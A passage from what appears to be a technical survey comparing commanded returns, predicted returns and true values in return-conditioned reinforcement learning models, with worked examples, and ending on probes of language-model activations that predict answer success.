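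2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned model trains on the trajectories, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

Paster and colleagues compared the method with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, a conventional method that learns values. The best possible average on each task is 1, and each score is the highest its method reached.

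| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The opponent in Connect Four has a 20% chance of never playing in the rightmost column. Paster and colleagues report that the ordinary return-conditioned model sometimes wrongly relies on the opponent making this mistake. They also trained that model and ESPER on varying amounts of data, and only ESPER improved with more data.

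A normal return-to-go is the return observed in one episode. ESPER instead uses an estimate of the average return from a style of play, so the command starts out close to the policy value.

Yang and colleagues object that the clusters hide luck in the next state but not in the reward. They also object that two quite different ways of acting can have the same average return, in which case a single command blends them. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others pass it on the right with equal success, a model that blends them could hit it.

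Their alternative conditions the model on a learned code for the future instead of a return. Training penalises the code for carrying information about the next reward or state that the history and the latest action do not already provide. At run time, a separate network estimates the average return for many candidate codes, and the program passes the code with the highest estimate to the policy. That network outputs the expected return explicitly, and the policy never receives it.

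### Near-determinism and coverage

Few environments are free of chance, so it matters how much chance a return-conditioned model can tolerate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far the policy value can fall below the command, for a perfectly trained model in an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. They make three assumptions:

- From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes collected the commanded return.
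- Each action has a usual reward and a usual next state, and the chance of anything else is at most ε.
- The program subtracts each reward from the command as the episode goes on.

The average shortfall is then at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

Suppose an episode lasts 10 steps, surprises occur once in 1,000 steps, and a tenth of the recorded episodes had the commanded return. The shortfall is then at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only one recorded episode in 1,000 had that return, the limit rises to about 100 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the possible 10. If there are no surprises, a model commanded to achieve the optimal value plays optimally, provided that return occurs in the data.

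When the command is higher than every recorded return, as it often is in practice, α is zero and the theorem doesn't apply, however predictable the environment is.

Luck probably explains little of the poor response to commands on HalfCheetah, since Paster and colleagues describe the simulated robots and the Atari games as deterministic or nearly so. Coverage can be a problem even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic game of H steps in which the first move decides how much a player can earn. In the training data, the probability of collecting k points is proportional to 0.1ᵏ after the better first move and 0.25ᵏ after the worse one. Any whole-number command below H/2 therefore favours the worse move. Commands above H/2 favour the better move, but such returns are so rare that learning from them takes on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded episodes,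 or ten billion for a 20-step game.

Dynamic programming, the standard way to calculate optimal values, does not need an example of a whole successful episode. It works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, so examples of the individual steps are enough. The optimal value can therefore be easy to calculate from a dataset even when no command makes a model trained on that dataset play optimally.

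Yang and Zhang prove that as the command to Q-ALIGN DT grows without limit, the model's action approaches the one that the critic rates highest, assuming that the data cover every action. The policy value then settles near the best that the critic can identify, while the command keeps growing.

### When a model's own actions count as evidence

Predicting someone else's return is different from predicting the model's own, even when the same network does both. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but it is never given the information the expert had.

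The model predicts the prize's location perfectly when the expert chooses, because the expert always opens the box that contains it. But when the model chooses, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is in that box, although the true chance is one half. The model has treated its own action as evidence about where the prize is, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

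If the prize is worth 1 and the frog −1, the behaviour value is 1 and the policy value is 0. The model predicts 1, which is correct for the expert but too high for the model itself. The optimal value depends on what the player can see. It is 1 for a player who knows where the prize is and 0 for one who doesn't.

To correct this, the model should treat its own action as an intervention, written do(a) in the theory of causality. An expert's choice of box is evidence of what the expert knew, but the model chooses without that knowledge, so it should learn only from what happens after it acts. Ortega and colleagues apply the same argument to commands. Choosing a goal or a return is also an action, and a model that treats the choice as an observed fact draws false conclusions about hidden features of the task. With the slot machines, a recorded return of 5 shows that a₀ was about to win, but a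 user typing 5 has no effect on the machine, which still loses half the time.

In longer tasks, the error can compound. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five actions, one of which gives a reward 75% of the time and the rest 25%. The recorded expert picks the best action 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that treats its own choices as the expert's multiplies the odds that an action is the best one, relative to any other, by 6 each time it picks that action. Getting no reward divides those odds by only 3, so they double each time the action fails. In two of three 20-round runs, the model settled mainly on a wrong action. When it treated its choices as interventions, it picked the best action in at least four of the last five rounds of every run.

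The problem disappears when the observations include everything the recorded players based their actions on. A Decision Transformer takes its own past actions as input, so it can make this error whenever the players in its data knew something it can't observe.

### Goals instead of returns

A model that takes a destination has a similar set of quantities, but not all of them are numbers. The *commanded goal* is a state. The *predicted end state*, where the episode will probably finish, is a state or a set of states with probabilities. The *chance of reaching the goal* is a number between 0 and 1. It depends on how actions are chosen, so it has a behaviour version, a policy version and an optimal version. If the model treats the command as a fact, the predicted end state is the goal and the chance is 1.

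The chance of reaching a goal is itself a kind of value. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, imagine drawing a random future moment, with nearer moments more likely, and asking whether the agent is at the goal then. The probability of a yes equals the expected discounted return under a reward for being at the goal. Bayes' formula then becomes

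P(a | s, goal) ∝ P(a | s) × (chance of reaching the goal after a),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Unlike the formula for returns, this one multiplies each action's share of the data by a value, specifically the behaviour value of taking that action. For this reason, Eysenbach and colleagues can prove that the resulting policy does at least as well at reaching the goal as the pooled data it learned from.

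However, the pooled data may be a low standard. If the agent that collected the data was pursuing particular goals, hindsight labelling first pools all its actions in a state, regardless of goal, and then reweights them. In an example with two goals that call for different actions, the new policy scores about 13% lower than the one that collected the data. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that repeating the procedure can make a policy steadily worse.

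*Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang et al., 2025) gives an example in which all three goal quantities differ. The data contain two trajectories, s₀ → s₂ → s₃ and s₁ → s₂ → g. An agent starts in s₀ with the commanded goal g. It can reach g through s₂, but the only recorded trajectory from s₀ to s₂ ends in s₃, so an ordinary goal-conditioned model tends to make the other available move, to s₄. For that model, the commanded goal is g, the end state to predict is s₄, and the chance of reaching g is 0.

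Lei and colleagues put the chance of reaching g under the behaviour policy at 1/2 if the agent moves to s₂, because one of the two recorded continuations from s₂ goes to g. This figure combines steps from different trajectories, whereas counting only whole trajectories from s₀ would give 0. The optimal chance is 1, since an agent in s₂ can choose the move that leads to g.

Their remedy is to give the policy a second input, the chance P of reaching the goal. During training, P is an estimate from the recorded data. At run time, the model predicts the highest chance that the data support, and the policy receives this estimate as a command and chooses an action conditioned on it. In s₀ this chance is 1/2, which only the move to s₂ offers, so the model correctly chooses that move.

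## Models that predict a return as well as receive one

Some outcome-conditioned models output a predicted return, or work alongside a critic that does. Researchers can compare this prediction with the command without searching the model's activations for it. The comparison needs care because the predictions don't all estimate the same quantity, and some programs calculate the command from the prediction.

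### Predicting success in the key-and-door world

Chen and colleagues tested whether a Decision Transformer could also serve as a critic, using the three-room grid world where an agent earns a point only if it brings the key to the door. Missing the key in the first room has no visible effect until the third. Because the return is either 0 or 1, the expected return equals the probability of success.

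For this experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model to output return tokens as well as actions. They withheld the first return-to-go and trained the model to predict it. The predicted probability of success changed throughout the episode in response to what happened. In one successful episode they examined, attention concentrated on the steps near the pickup of the key and the arrival at the door.

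The training data came from random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time, so the correct prediction before the first move is 0.031. Suppose the random player picks up the key in a fifth of all episodes. The correct prediction then rises to 0.031 / 0.2 = 0.155 at the pickup, and it drops to 0 if the agent leaves the first room without the key. These are behaviour values, the random player's chances of success from each point. The policy value of a model commanded to succeed is much higher. One such model, trained on 10,000 random trajectories, succeeded 94.6% of the time, about thirty times the behaviour value at the start.

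Chen and colleagues mention withholding the first return token but don't mention withholding later ones. In this game, the return-to-go stays the same until the final reward, so any true return token would reveal the result. The running prediction is therefore a real forecast only if they withheld the later tokens too.

### Drawing the command from a forecast

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had a model generate its own command while finding the shortest path through a network of 20 nodes. The model had trained on 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each. It predicted a probability for each possible path length, and the program multiplied the probability of a path of *k* steps by (11 − *k*)¹⁰. This raised the probability of a 3-step path relative to a 6-step path by a factor of about 110. The program then sampled a length from the reweighted probabilities, and the model acted on it.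 The paths closely matched the shortest possible ones, and 15.8% of them joined pieces of different recorded walks.

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to 41 Atari games with a single network. The data record other agents' play at every stage from beginner to expert, so plain imitation would often produce mediocre play. The original Decision Transformer places the return-to-go before the current state, but this model starts each step with the image (36 tokens), followed by the return, the action and the reward. The network can therefore predict the return from the image before it receives a return for that step.

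The prediction is a probability for each whole-number return from −20 to 100. The program tilts these probabilities toward high returns:

P_tilted(R) ∝ P(R) × exp(κ × (R + 20) / 120), with κ = 10.

It then samples a return from the tilted distribution and enters it as the command, and the network predicts an action. The process repeats at the next step.

A forecast with only three possible returns shows the effect. An increase of 30 points multiplies the weight by exp(2.5), or about 12.2.

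| Return | Forecast | Factor, relative to a return of 10 | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.28 | 12.2 | 3.41 | 0.48 |
| 70 | 0.02 | 148.4 | 2.97 | 0.42 |

The average forecast is 19.6, and the average command is 49.6. If the game goes badly and the forecast changes to 0.95, 0.05 and 0, the average forecast falls to 11.5 and the average command falls to 21.7, even though κ has not changed. The command and the estimate are correlated by design, because the program draws the command from the forecast. The user independently sets only κ.

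At the start of the model's four-frame window, the forecast estimates the behaviour value, averaged over all the players in the data. Later in the window, it may be closer to the return assuming the previous command is true, which is that command again. This is because each return-to-go in the training data equals the previous one minus a reward, so an ideal forecaster with access to the previous return token would mostly repeat it, and at run time that token is a sampled command. Lee and colleagues found that regenerating every return in the window at each step worked well. The first return in the window then depends on no earlier command.

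The method improved play. Lee and colleagues measured scores relative to a human player's and averaged them over the middle half of the games. The model scored 126%, compared with 101% for its training data, and it beat an otherwise similar imitation model on 31 of the 41 games. An alternative without κ, which draws 128 returns from the forecast and keeps the highest, worked about as well.

### When the forecast is wrong

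A perfect forecast would give an impossible return a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any factor leaves zero, so it would never lead to a command for that return. But the tilt greatly magnifies small errors at the top of the range. If the network in the example also gave a return of 100 a mistaken probability of 0.001, the tilt would raise it to about 0.20. Lee and colleagues sample only from the more probable values, which may remove some of these errors.

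Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found that such commands arise. They compared the model's forecasts with the returns recorded for each game. In Breakout, the forecasts were skewed toward lower returns than the data, and in Amidar they had a clearly different shape. They plotted the tilted distribution for two games, and in both it gave weight to returns between 60 and 100, which no recorded episode had reached.

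They made two changes, neither of which required retraining:

- They replaced the exponential factor with the share of recorded episodes at each return that came from an expert, counting the last 10% of an agent's training episodes as expert play.
- They blended the model's forecast with the recorded frequencies of returns. The worse the forecasts matched those frequencies over the first 20 steps, the more weight the frequencies received.

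Over 39 games, the aggregate score rose from 1.35 to 1.73, where 1 is human level. Replacing the factor alone gave 1.61 and blending alone gave 1.37, so most of the improvement came from commanding returns that experts had obtained. Blending also makes the command depend less on what is happening on the screen where the forecast is poor, because the recorded frequencies are the same at every step of a game.

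### Learned return prompts

A preset command should be high and also occur in the data. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, argue that one preset number cannot meet both conditions, but that a new prediction in each state can. If bad luck leads the agent to a poor state, the new prediction is lower, whereas a preset command falls only by the rewards collected. They describe two methods that work this way. Reinformer predicts an upper expectile of the recorded returns, and Autotuned Decision Transformer takes its targets from a critic.

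An expectile is an average that weights errors unevenly. For the 0.99 expectile, a squared error counts 99 times as much when the prediction is too low as when it is too high, so the result lies near the top of the range. An upper expectile of recorded returns therefore favours luck as well as skill. The critic behind Autotuned Decision Transformer averages over the chance outcomes that follow each action before taking an upper expectile over the actions.

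The slot-machine game, where the actions average −5, −2.5 and 1, shows how much this order matters:

| Prediction from the same recorded games | Value |
|---|---|
| Average return (the behaviour value) | −2.17 |
| 70% quantile of returns | 1 |
| 90% quantile of returns | 5 |
| 0.99 expectile of returns | 4.59 |
| 0.99 expectile of the actions' average returns | 0.91 |
| Optimal value | 1 |

The expectile over actions is close to the optimal value because it averages each action's returns before giving more weight to the better actions. The 70% quantile equals the optimal value only by coincidence. If the safe action paid 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, that quantile would still be 1, but the optimal value would be −2.5. The expectile of returns is close to the largest prize, which is a possible outcome of only the worst action.

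*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses quantiles to choose notifications for LinkedIn users. For each candidate notification, the model chooses between a push message, a badge on the app icon and nothing. The system cannot subtract rewards from the command as usual, because it often has to make the next decision before it knows whether the user clicked. Ocejo and colleagues warn that a command outside a reasonable range may be very different from the return the model can expect.

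The model learns to predict several quantiles of the future return from the user's history. The loss for the 70% quantile is 0.7 per unit of error when the prediction is too low and 0.3 when it is too high, so the total loss is smallest when 70% of the returns lie below the prediction. At run time, an engineer chooses a quantile level for each kind of reward, and the program interpolates between the learned quantiles. For example, if the median is 2 and the 75% quantile is 3, choosing the 60% quantile gives a commanded return of 2.4.

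This prediction is a point in the distribution whose average is the behaviour value, and is not itself one of the five quantities. The behaviour is mostly that of LinkedIn's previous system. In live tests, replacing one fixed command for each group of users with learned commands cut notifications by 1.18% and raised the click rate by 0.43%, with no significant change in how often people visited.

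The quantile level helps separate the command from the estimate because engineers can change it while the user's history stays the same. In a series of live notification tests, the click rate rose as Ocejo and colleagues raised the level for the click reward, so the command had an effect that the state alone can't explain. A higher quantile doesn't always help, however. In the slot-machine game, moving from the 70% to the 90% quantile would lower the policy value from −0.17 to −5.

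### Choosing the action whose value matches the command

Doctor is a system that keeps the command and the prediction apart until it chooses an action. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, train one transformer with two kinds of output. One fills in hidden parts of recorded trajectories, including actions, and the other is a critic that predicts the return after an action. (Q-ALIGN DT, by contrast, uses its critic only during training.) Each step then goes as follows:

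1. The user or the program supplies a commanded return *g*.
2. The program samples a number of returns close to *g*, and the model proposes an action for each.
3. The critic predicts the return that would follow each proposed action.
4. The program executes the action whose predicted return is closest to *g*, then subtracts the reward from *g*.

The critic learns only from recorded actions. It compares its prediction at one step with the reward plus its prediction at the next, and an adjustable weight sets how much underestimates count relative to overestimates. If both count equally, the critic estimates the behaviour value of taking the action. Giving underestimates more weight moves its estimate toward the value of the better recorded continuations, and so toward the optimal value.

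Neither setting gives the value of the policy Doctor follows, because Doctor continues under a falling command. In the small game, a critic that learned from the coin-tosser predicts a return of 2.5 for going left from room A and 2 for going right. If a user commands 1 and the candidates include both moves, Doctor goes right, because 2 is closer to 1 than 2.5 is, and the episode ends with a return of 2. An ordinary return-conditioned model would go left, walk out of room B and get exactly 1. Doctor misses this route because the critic's prediction for going left is based on a player who opens the chest in room B half the time.

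When the command is higher than every candidate's predicted return, the closest candidate is the one with the highest prediction, so raising the command further has no effect. In room A, Doctor goes left whether the command is 10 or 1,000, and the prediction is 2.5 in both cases. The command and the estimate can therefore be far apart.

Pei and colleagues prove a limit on how far the chosen action's true value can be from the command at a single step. If the best available candidate's true value is within 0.5 of the command, and the critic is never wrong by more than 0.2, the chosen action's true value is within 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9 of the command. Over a whole episode, they expect closer agreement only as a trend.

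They measured how far achieved returns were from commanded ones on three robot tasks, with and without the selection step:

| Data | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 26.2 | 16.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Walker, medium | 28.6 | 12.0 |

The difference on Hopper is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the other two are substantial. These drops in error suggest that the critic's predictions contain information about the actions, not just the sampled return. The critic could repeat the sampled return because it shares a transformer with the action generator, and that transformer's input includes the return. If it did, the program would always choose the action that the model proposed for the sampled return nearest to *g*, which is nearly the same as not selecting at all.

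### Robot policies with a constant command

Some recent robot policies replace the commanded return with a label, "positive" or "negative". The label describes an action's *advantage*, which is its expected return minus the value of the state. In the small game, the coin-tosser's value in room B is 1.5, so opening the chest has an advantage of +1.5 and walking out has an advantage of −1.5. In room A, going left has an advantage of 1 + 1.5 − 2.25 = +0.25 and going right has an advantage of −0.25.

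A critic estimates the advantage of each recorded action, and a program converts the estimate to a label. The policy learns to imitate each action given its label. At run time, the program always sets the label to "positive". *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how π\*0.6, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, receives the label as text, with the words "Advantage: positive" in its prompt.

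A technique called classifier-free guidance can strengthen the effect of the label. These policies produce an action by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps, and the network predicts the direction *v* of each step. During training, the program sometimes leaves the label blank, so the same network learns to predict with and without it. At run time, the program combines the two predictions:

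v = v_blank + w × (v_positive − v_blank).

With *w* = 1, this is ordinary conditioning on "positive". A larger *w* pushes the action further in the direction that distinguishes positive examples from the data as a whole. *Value as Memory* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that the method is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy if the probability of a positive label rises with the advantage.

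The labels measure different things depending on the critic. Yu and colleagues train theirs to predict success, using data from demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts. It estimates a behaviour value for this mixture, and should come closer to the policy value as the robot's recent attempts are added to the data. The ALIGN estimator learns from pairs of camera views whether one comes more than 30 frames after the other in a normal demonstration, and predicts none of the five quantities. Each step is then labelled by comparing the current view with the view 50 frames earlier. Wang and colleagues state that this signal represents progress on the task, not a calibrated advantage.

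ALIGN also shows that how a label enters the network affects the robot's performance. With identical labels, a robot stacked bowls in 70.0% of 30 attempts when the label was part of the text prompt, and in 90.0% when the label directly adjusted every layer of the network that produces the movements. For hanging a key on a hook, the rates were 40.0% and 56.7%. When Wang and colleagues switched the label and held everything else fixed, the predicted movements changed more consistently if the label adjusted the layers directly.

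In these designs the policy normally receives only the label, and the prediction stays in the critic. Yu and colleagues give their policy both as inputs. The program supplies a constant request for high advantage, and the critic, a separate network, supplies its last few predictions, which help the policy distinguish similar-looking stages of a task. When they replaced the critic with an earlier version at run time and kept the policy unchanged, the success rate fell on all three of their tasks, in one case from 76.7% to 40.0%. The policy therefore uses the predictions, although part of the drop may have come from giving it predictions unlike those it was trained on.

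### When no better action exists

The recorded player's average advantage in any state is zero by definition, so either some action is better than average or all of the player's actions are equally good. If they are equally good, only luck and the critic's errors can separate positive examples from negative ones. If these affect all actions alike, the fraction in Bayes' formula is 1, and a request for "positive" produces ordinary imitation of the data. Guidance then has no effect at any strength, because the difference between v_positive and v_blank is zero.

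A strict threshold can cause a different problem. Yu and colleagues call an action positive if its advantage reaches a chosen percentile of the advantages in the latest batch of data. If a program applies this rule to the coin-tosser's games and accepts only the top tenth of steps, the threshold is 1.5, which only opening the chest reaches. Every step in room A then counts as negative, even the better move. When the policy receives "positive" in room A, it has no positive examples from that room to draw on, so its action depends on how the network generalises from other states.

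The constant command also contains no information about the chance of success. A robot one step from finishing and a robot that has already ruined the task both receive "positive", while an accurate critic would predict a value near 1 for the first and near 0 for the second.

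## Whether a model forms a value estimate it was not trained to report

A Decision Transformer has no critic, and its training loss scores only the actions it predicts. One might still expect it to estimate its return internally, since it is hard to see how a model could act well without some idea of what its actions will bring. The argument has three steps:

1. The right action under a command depends on what each available action leads to.
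2. A network that chooses well must therefore carry information about what actions lead to.
3. The network therefore holds an estimate of the return it will get.

### From good choices to a stored estimate

The right action depends on outcomes, but training scores a return-conditioned model on how well it matches recorded actions, not on the returns its actions produce. By that standard, a₀ is a good choice in the slot-machine game under a command of 5, although it loses 5 points on average.

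A good policy also needs less information about outcomes than it might seem. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical version of the argument, which they present as motivation and not as proof. It comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied as well as for its score. The best policy there satisfies

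log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ,

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, V(s) is the value of the state, and τ sets how random the policy is. The action probabilities therefore determine how much better one action is than another, but they don't determine V(s). If every action in room B of the small game paid 10 points more, each Q and V would rise by 10 and the policy would stay the same.

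Return-conditioned models have a similar gap. Suppose a second player tosses a coin in room A, like the coin-tosser, but opens the chest in room B nine times out of ten. This raises the behaviour value of room B from 1.5 to 2.7 and that of room A from 2.25 to 2.85. Hindsight labelling still yields the same five kinds of entry for both players, because each return from a room goes with only one action. A perfectly trained model therefore makes the same choice under every recorded command, whichever player's games it was trained on. The network can reach the same training loss without ever computing the behaviour value.

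The argument is weakest where it infers a stored estimate from the presence of information. The five-row lookup table for the small game plays perfectly without storing any estimate. Someone who knew the rules could work out what the table's moves will earn, but that person, not the table, would be doing the calculation. The rules Bloom found in his gridworld model pair a command and a feature of the state with an action, and they need no intermediate value either.

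Real tasks have too many situations to list in a table. With 20 yes-or-no features and 100 possible commands, a table would need about 105 million rows. A network has to compress this information, and one way is to compute a few intermediate quantities that are useful in many situations. The expected return could be one of these quantities, but so could a robot's speed or its distance from a goal, which may rise and fall with the return without being an estimate of it. The need for compression makes some intermediate quantity likely but doesn't determine which one.

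### What choices between goals reveal

A theorem about goal-conditioned agents seems to support the argument. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good enough at a varied set of goals must have learned a world model. They use "world model" to mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

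The proof shows how an observer could recover these probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot's gripper lifts a cup on 35% of attempts. The observer doesn't know this number and can't look inside the robot, but can set it a goal that it may satisfy in either of two ways:

- Light a green lamp, then make 20 attempts and lift the cup at most *k* times.
- Light a blue lamp, then make 20 attempts and lift the cup more than *k* times.

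The robot commits to one alternative by lighting a lamp before the attempts begin. The chance of at most 6 lifts in 20 is about 42%, so when *k* is 6 a capable robot lights the blue lamp. The chance of at most 7 is about 60%, so when *k* is 7 it lights the green one. An observer who tries every *k* sees the choice switch between 6 and 7 and can infer that the gripper succeeds about a third of the time. More attempts give a more precise estimate.

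Richens and colleagues make several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent observes the full state and does not choose at random.
- For every goal made of up to *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If the true probability is *p*, the recovered estimate is then wrong by at most

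√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the gripper, with δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 for goals of up to 41 sub-goals and 0.04 for goals of up to 401. Even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9), the limit is about 0.03 for goals of up to 4,001 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trained agents and recovered accurate models even from some that fell well short of the assumed competence.

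The result fails for agents that pursue only goals about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such agents give no useful bound on the transition probabilities. For example, if one grip works 10% of the time, a robot that chooses perfectly will pick the other grip whether that one works 90% or 20% of the time.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of the state. For the theorem to apply to a random agent, the agent must achieve more than half of the best possible success rate (δ < 1/2). Otherwise it could choose the lamp by coin toss every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

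Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. Without this simplification, the agent must be competent at goals such as "exactly 7 lifts in 20 attempts", which covers 77,520 possible orders of success and failure. In the simpler version, each alternative is a single sequence. The robot might choose between lifting the cup on the next attempt and missing it several times in a row. Its chance of lifting the cup once is 0.35, of missing twice about 0.42, and of missing three times about 0.27. It therefore chooses two misses over one lift, but one lift over three misses. These two choices alone place the gripper's success rate between 0.32 and 0.38.

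In the extension to partial observability, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts, so only its first choice needs any thought. The goals also refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, the agent would not need to know the underlying probabilities, and that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

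Richens and colleagues describe the world model as "encoded in their policy", which is accurate if "encoded in" means "recoverable from". In the gripper example, the number appears only at the end of the observer's calculation, after many questions. A lookup table that lists a lamp colour for every goal would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, even though it would contain only lamp colours. Because the theorem holds for any architecture, it can't be used to tell this table from a network that computes the probability.

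The theorem also concerns transition probabilities, not returns. Someone who knows that the gripper works 35% of the time can calculate that the chance of at least one lift in three attempts is 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%, but an agent that has the 35% figure may never do this calculation. The method doesn't carry over directly to a Decision Transformer either, which takes a single number as its command and so can't be offered a choice between two goals.

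### Language models that predict their own success

Only examining a network's activations can show whether it stores an estimate of its return. The closest evidence comes from language models that solve problems with checkable answers, though these models receive a question and no commanded return. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer. This probability is a policy value because the model itself writes the rest of the solution.

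To distinguish better answers from worse ones, reinforcement learning for language models needs an estimate of how often the model answers each question correctly. One common approach trains a second network, called a critic, that is about the same size as the model. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called POISE that replaces the critic with a linear probe.

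The probe reads activations from one layer, averaged over the last few tokens of the question and the last few tokens of the model's reasoning. It also reads the model's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The label is the share of correct answers among the model's other attempts at the same question, so whether the reasoning in this attempt is right isn't enough to predict it.

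On one set of mathematics problems, the probe's predictions for Qwen3-4B had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's success rate over eight attempts, compared with 0.68 for a separately trained critic. The probe had the higher correlation in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. However, the critic was given only the question, while the probe was also given the reasoning. Both were trained on only 4,096 examples, which probably favours a small probe over a full-sized network.

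Choi and colleagues then varied the probe's inputs, again on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B:

| Input to the probe | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| Length of the response | 0.49 |
| Activations at the question | 0.57 |
| Entropy | 0.78 |
| Activations at the reasoning | 0.82 |
| Both sets of activations and entropy | 0.83 |

With only the activations at the question, the probe does worse than the critic did, so the probe's advantage seems to come mostly from access to the reasoning. The entropy result matters more for whether the model has a hidden estimate, because entropy can be calculated from the model's output probabilities alone and predicts success almost as well as all the predictors combined. The activations may contain a separate estimate of success, or they may mainly reflect how uncertain the model is about its next words.

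The probe's predictions are accurate enough to be useful in training. Choi and colleagues refit the probe as training changed the model, and its accuracy stayed steady. Over 17 benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1 after training with POISE and 57.2 after training with a full-sized critic. The training program uses the prediction by subtracting it from the reward. The comparison of inputs leaves the model's activations unchanged, so it doesn't test whether the model itself uses the information when it writes.

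### Removing the coordinates that predict success

Xu and colleagues changed the model's activations. Their probe is a small two-layer network that reads the activations at one layer and predicts whether the model's final answer will be correct. They trained it to match its prediction at each token to its prediction at the next, and its last prediction to the actual result. They then tested it at the end of the question, before the model had written any of its answer.

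Xu and colleagues measure the probe by AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong, so guessing yields 0.5. Averaged over four models and two test sets, the probe reached 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the length of the question, 0.60 for a linear probe on all the activations, and 0.52 for the model's stated confidence. On the smallest model, question length beat the probe on both test sets. Xu and colleagues also reported the probe's score at the number of inputs that worked best, which slightly inflates it. Much of what the probe detects before the answer begins could therefore be the difficulty of the question. On another test set, a probe that read the end of the finished answer mostly scored above 0.8.

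Xu and colleagues found that the probe scored about as well when they kept only 1% of its inputs, the coordinates of the activation vector to which it gave the most weight. They call these coordinates "value neurons". To test whether the model's performance depends on them, they set them to zero in one layer at a time and measured the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The table gives averages over four layers, with 1% of the coordinates set to zero each time.

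| Coordinates set to zero | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2 |
| Chosen at random | 74.6 |
| Chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4 |
| Chosen by the size of the weights | 71.6 |
| Chosen by Wanda, a method for pruning networks | 65.8 |
| Chosen by the value probe | 20.3 |

Removing them from the second layer also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, an easier set of mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy changed by less than 4 points.

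The coordinates clearly matter for reasoning, but the experiment doesn't establish that they matter because they carry an estimate of success. Removing them in one layer cut accuracy on MATH500 to 1.2%. A model that had lost only its estimate of success should still be able to do some arithmetic, so the removal probably destroyed other information too. A more specific test would raise or lower the estimate and check whether the model's choices change accordingly. Xu and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and note that a probe trained on different answers might select different coordinates, and that the selected coordinates may overlap with those with unusually large activations.

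They compared probes trained on a base model, which had never been trained to maximise a reward, with probes trained on two versions of it that had gone through reinforcement learning. About 28% of the coordinates in the top 1% for either the base model or a trained version were in the top 1% for both, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. The value-related coordinates seem to exist before any training on rewards, unless the overlap comes from coordinates with large activations.

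The same study looked for signals that the model's chance of success had changed. Xu and colleagues estimated this chance before and after each paragraph of a solution by sampling completions, and trained a second probe to predict the difference. They kept only paragraphs that changed the chance by more than 30 percentage points. On one model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.28 over all layers. The probe still helped choose between possible next steps. When a program generated four candidates for each step and kept the one the probe rated highest, three models averaged 72.3% on MATH500, compared with 66.1% when it kept one at random.

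### Comparing next tokens within one solution

A probe that compares different questions can do well by recognising hard ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, removed this shortcut by comparing possible next tokens at the same point in a solution. They took 500 partial solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, each cut off where the model was unsure how to continue, and listed every next token with a probability of at least 1%. For each candidate, they sampled 128 completions and recorded the share that reached the right answer. Each candidate's label is its share minus the average for all candidates at that point.

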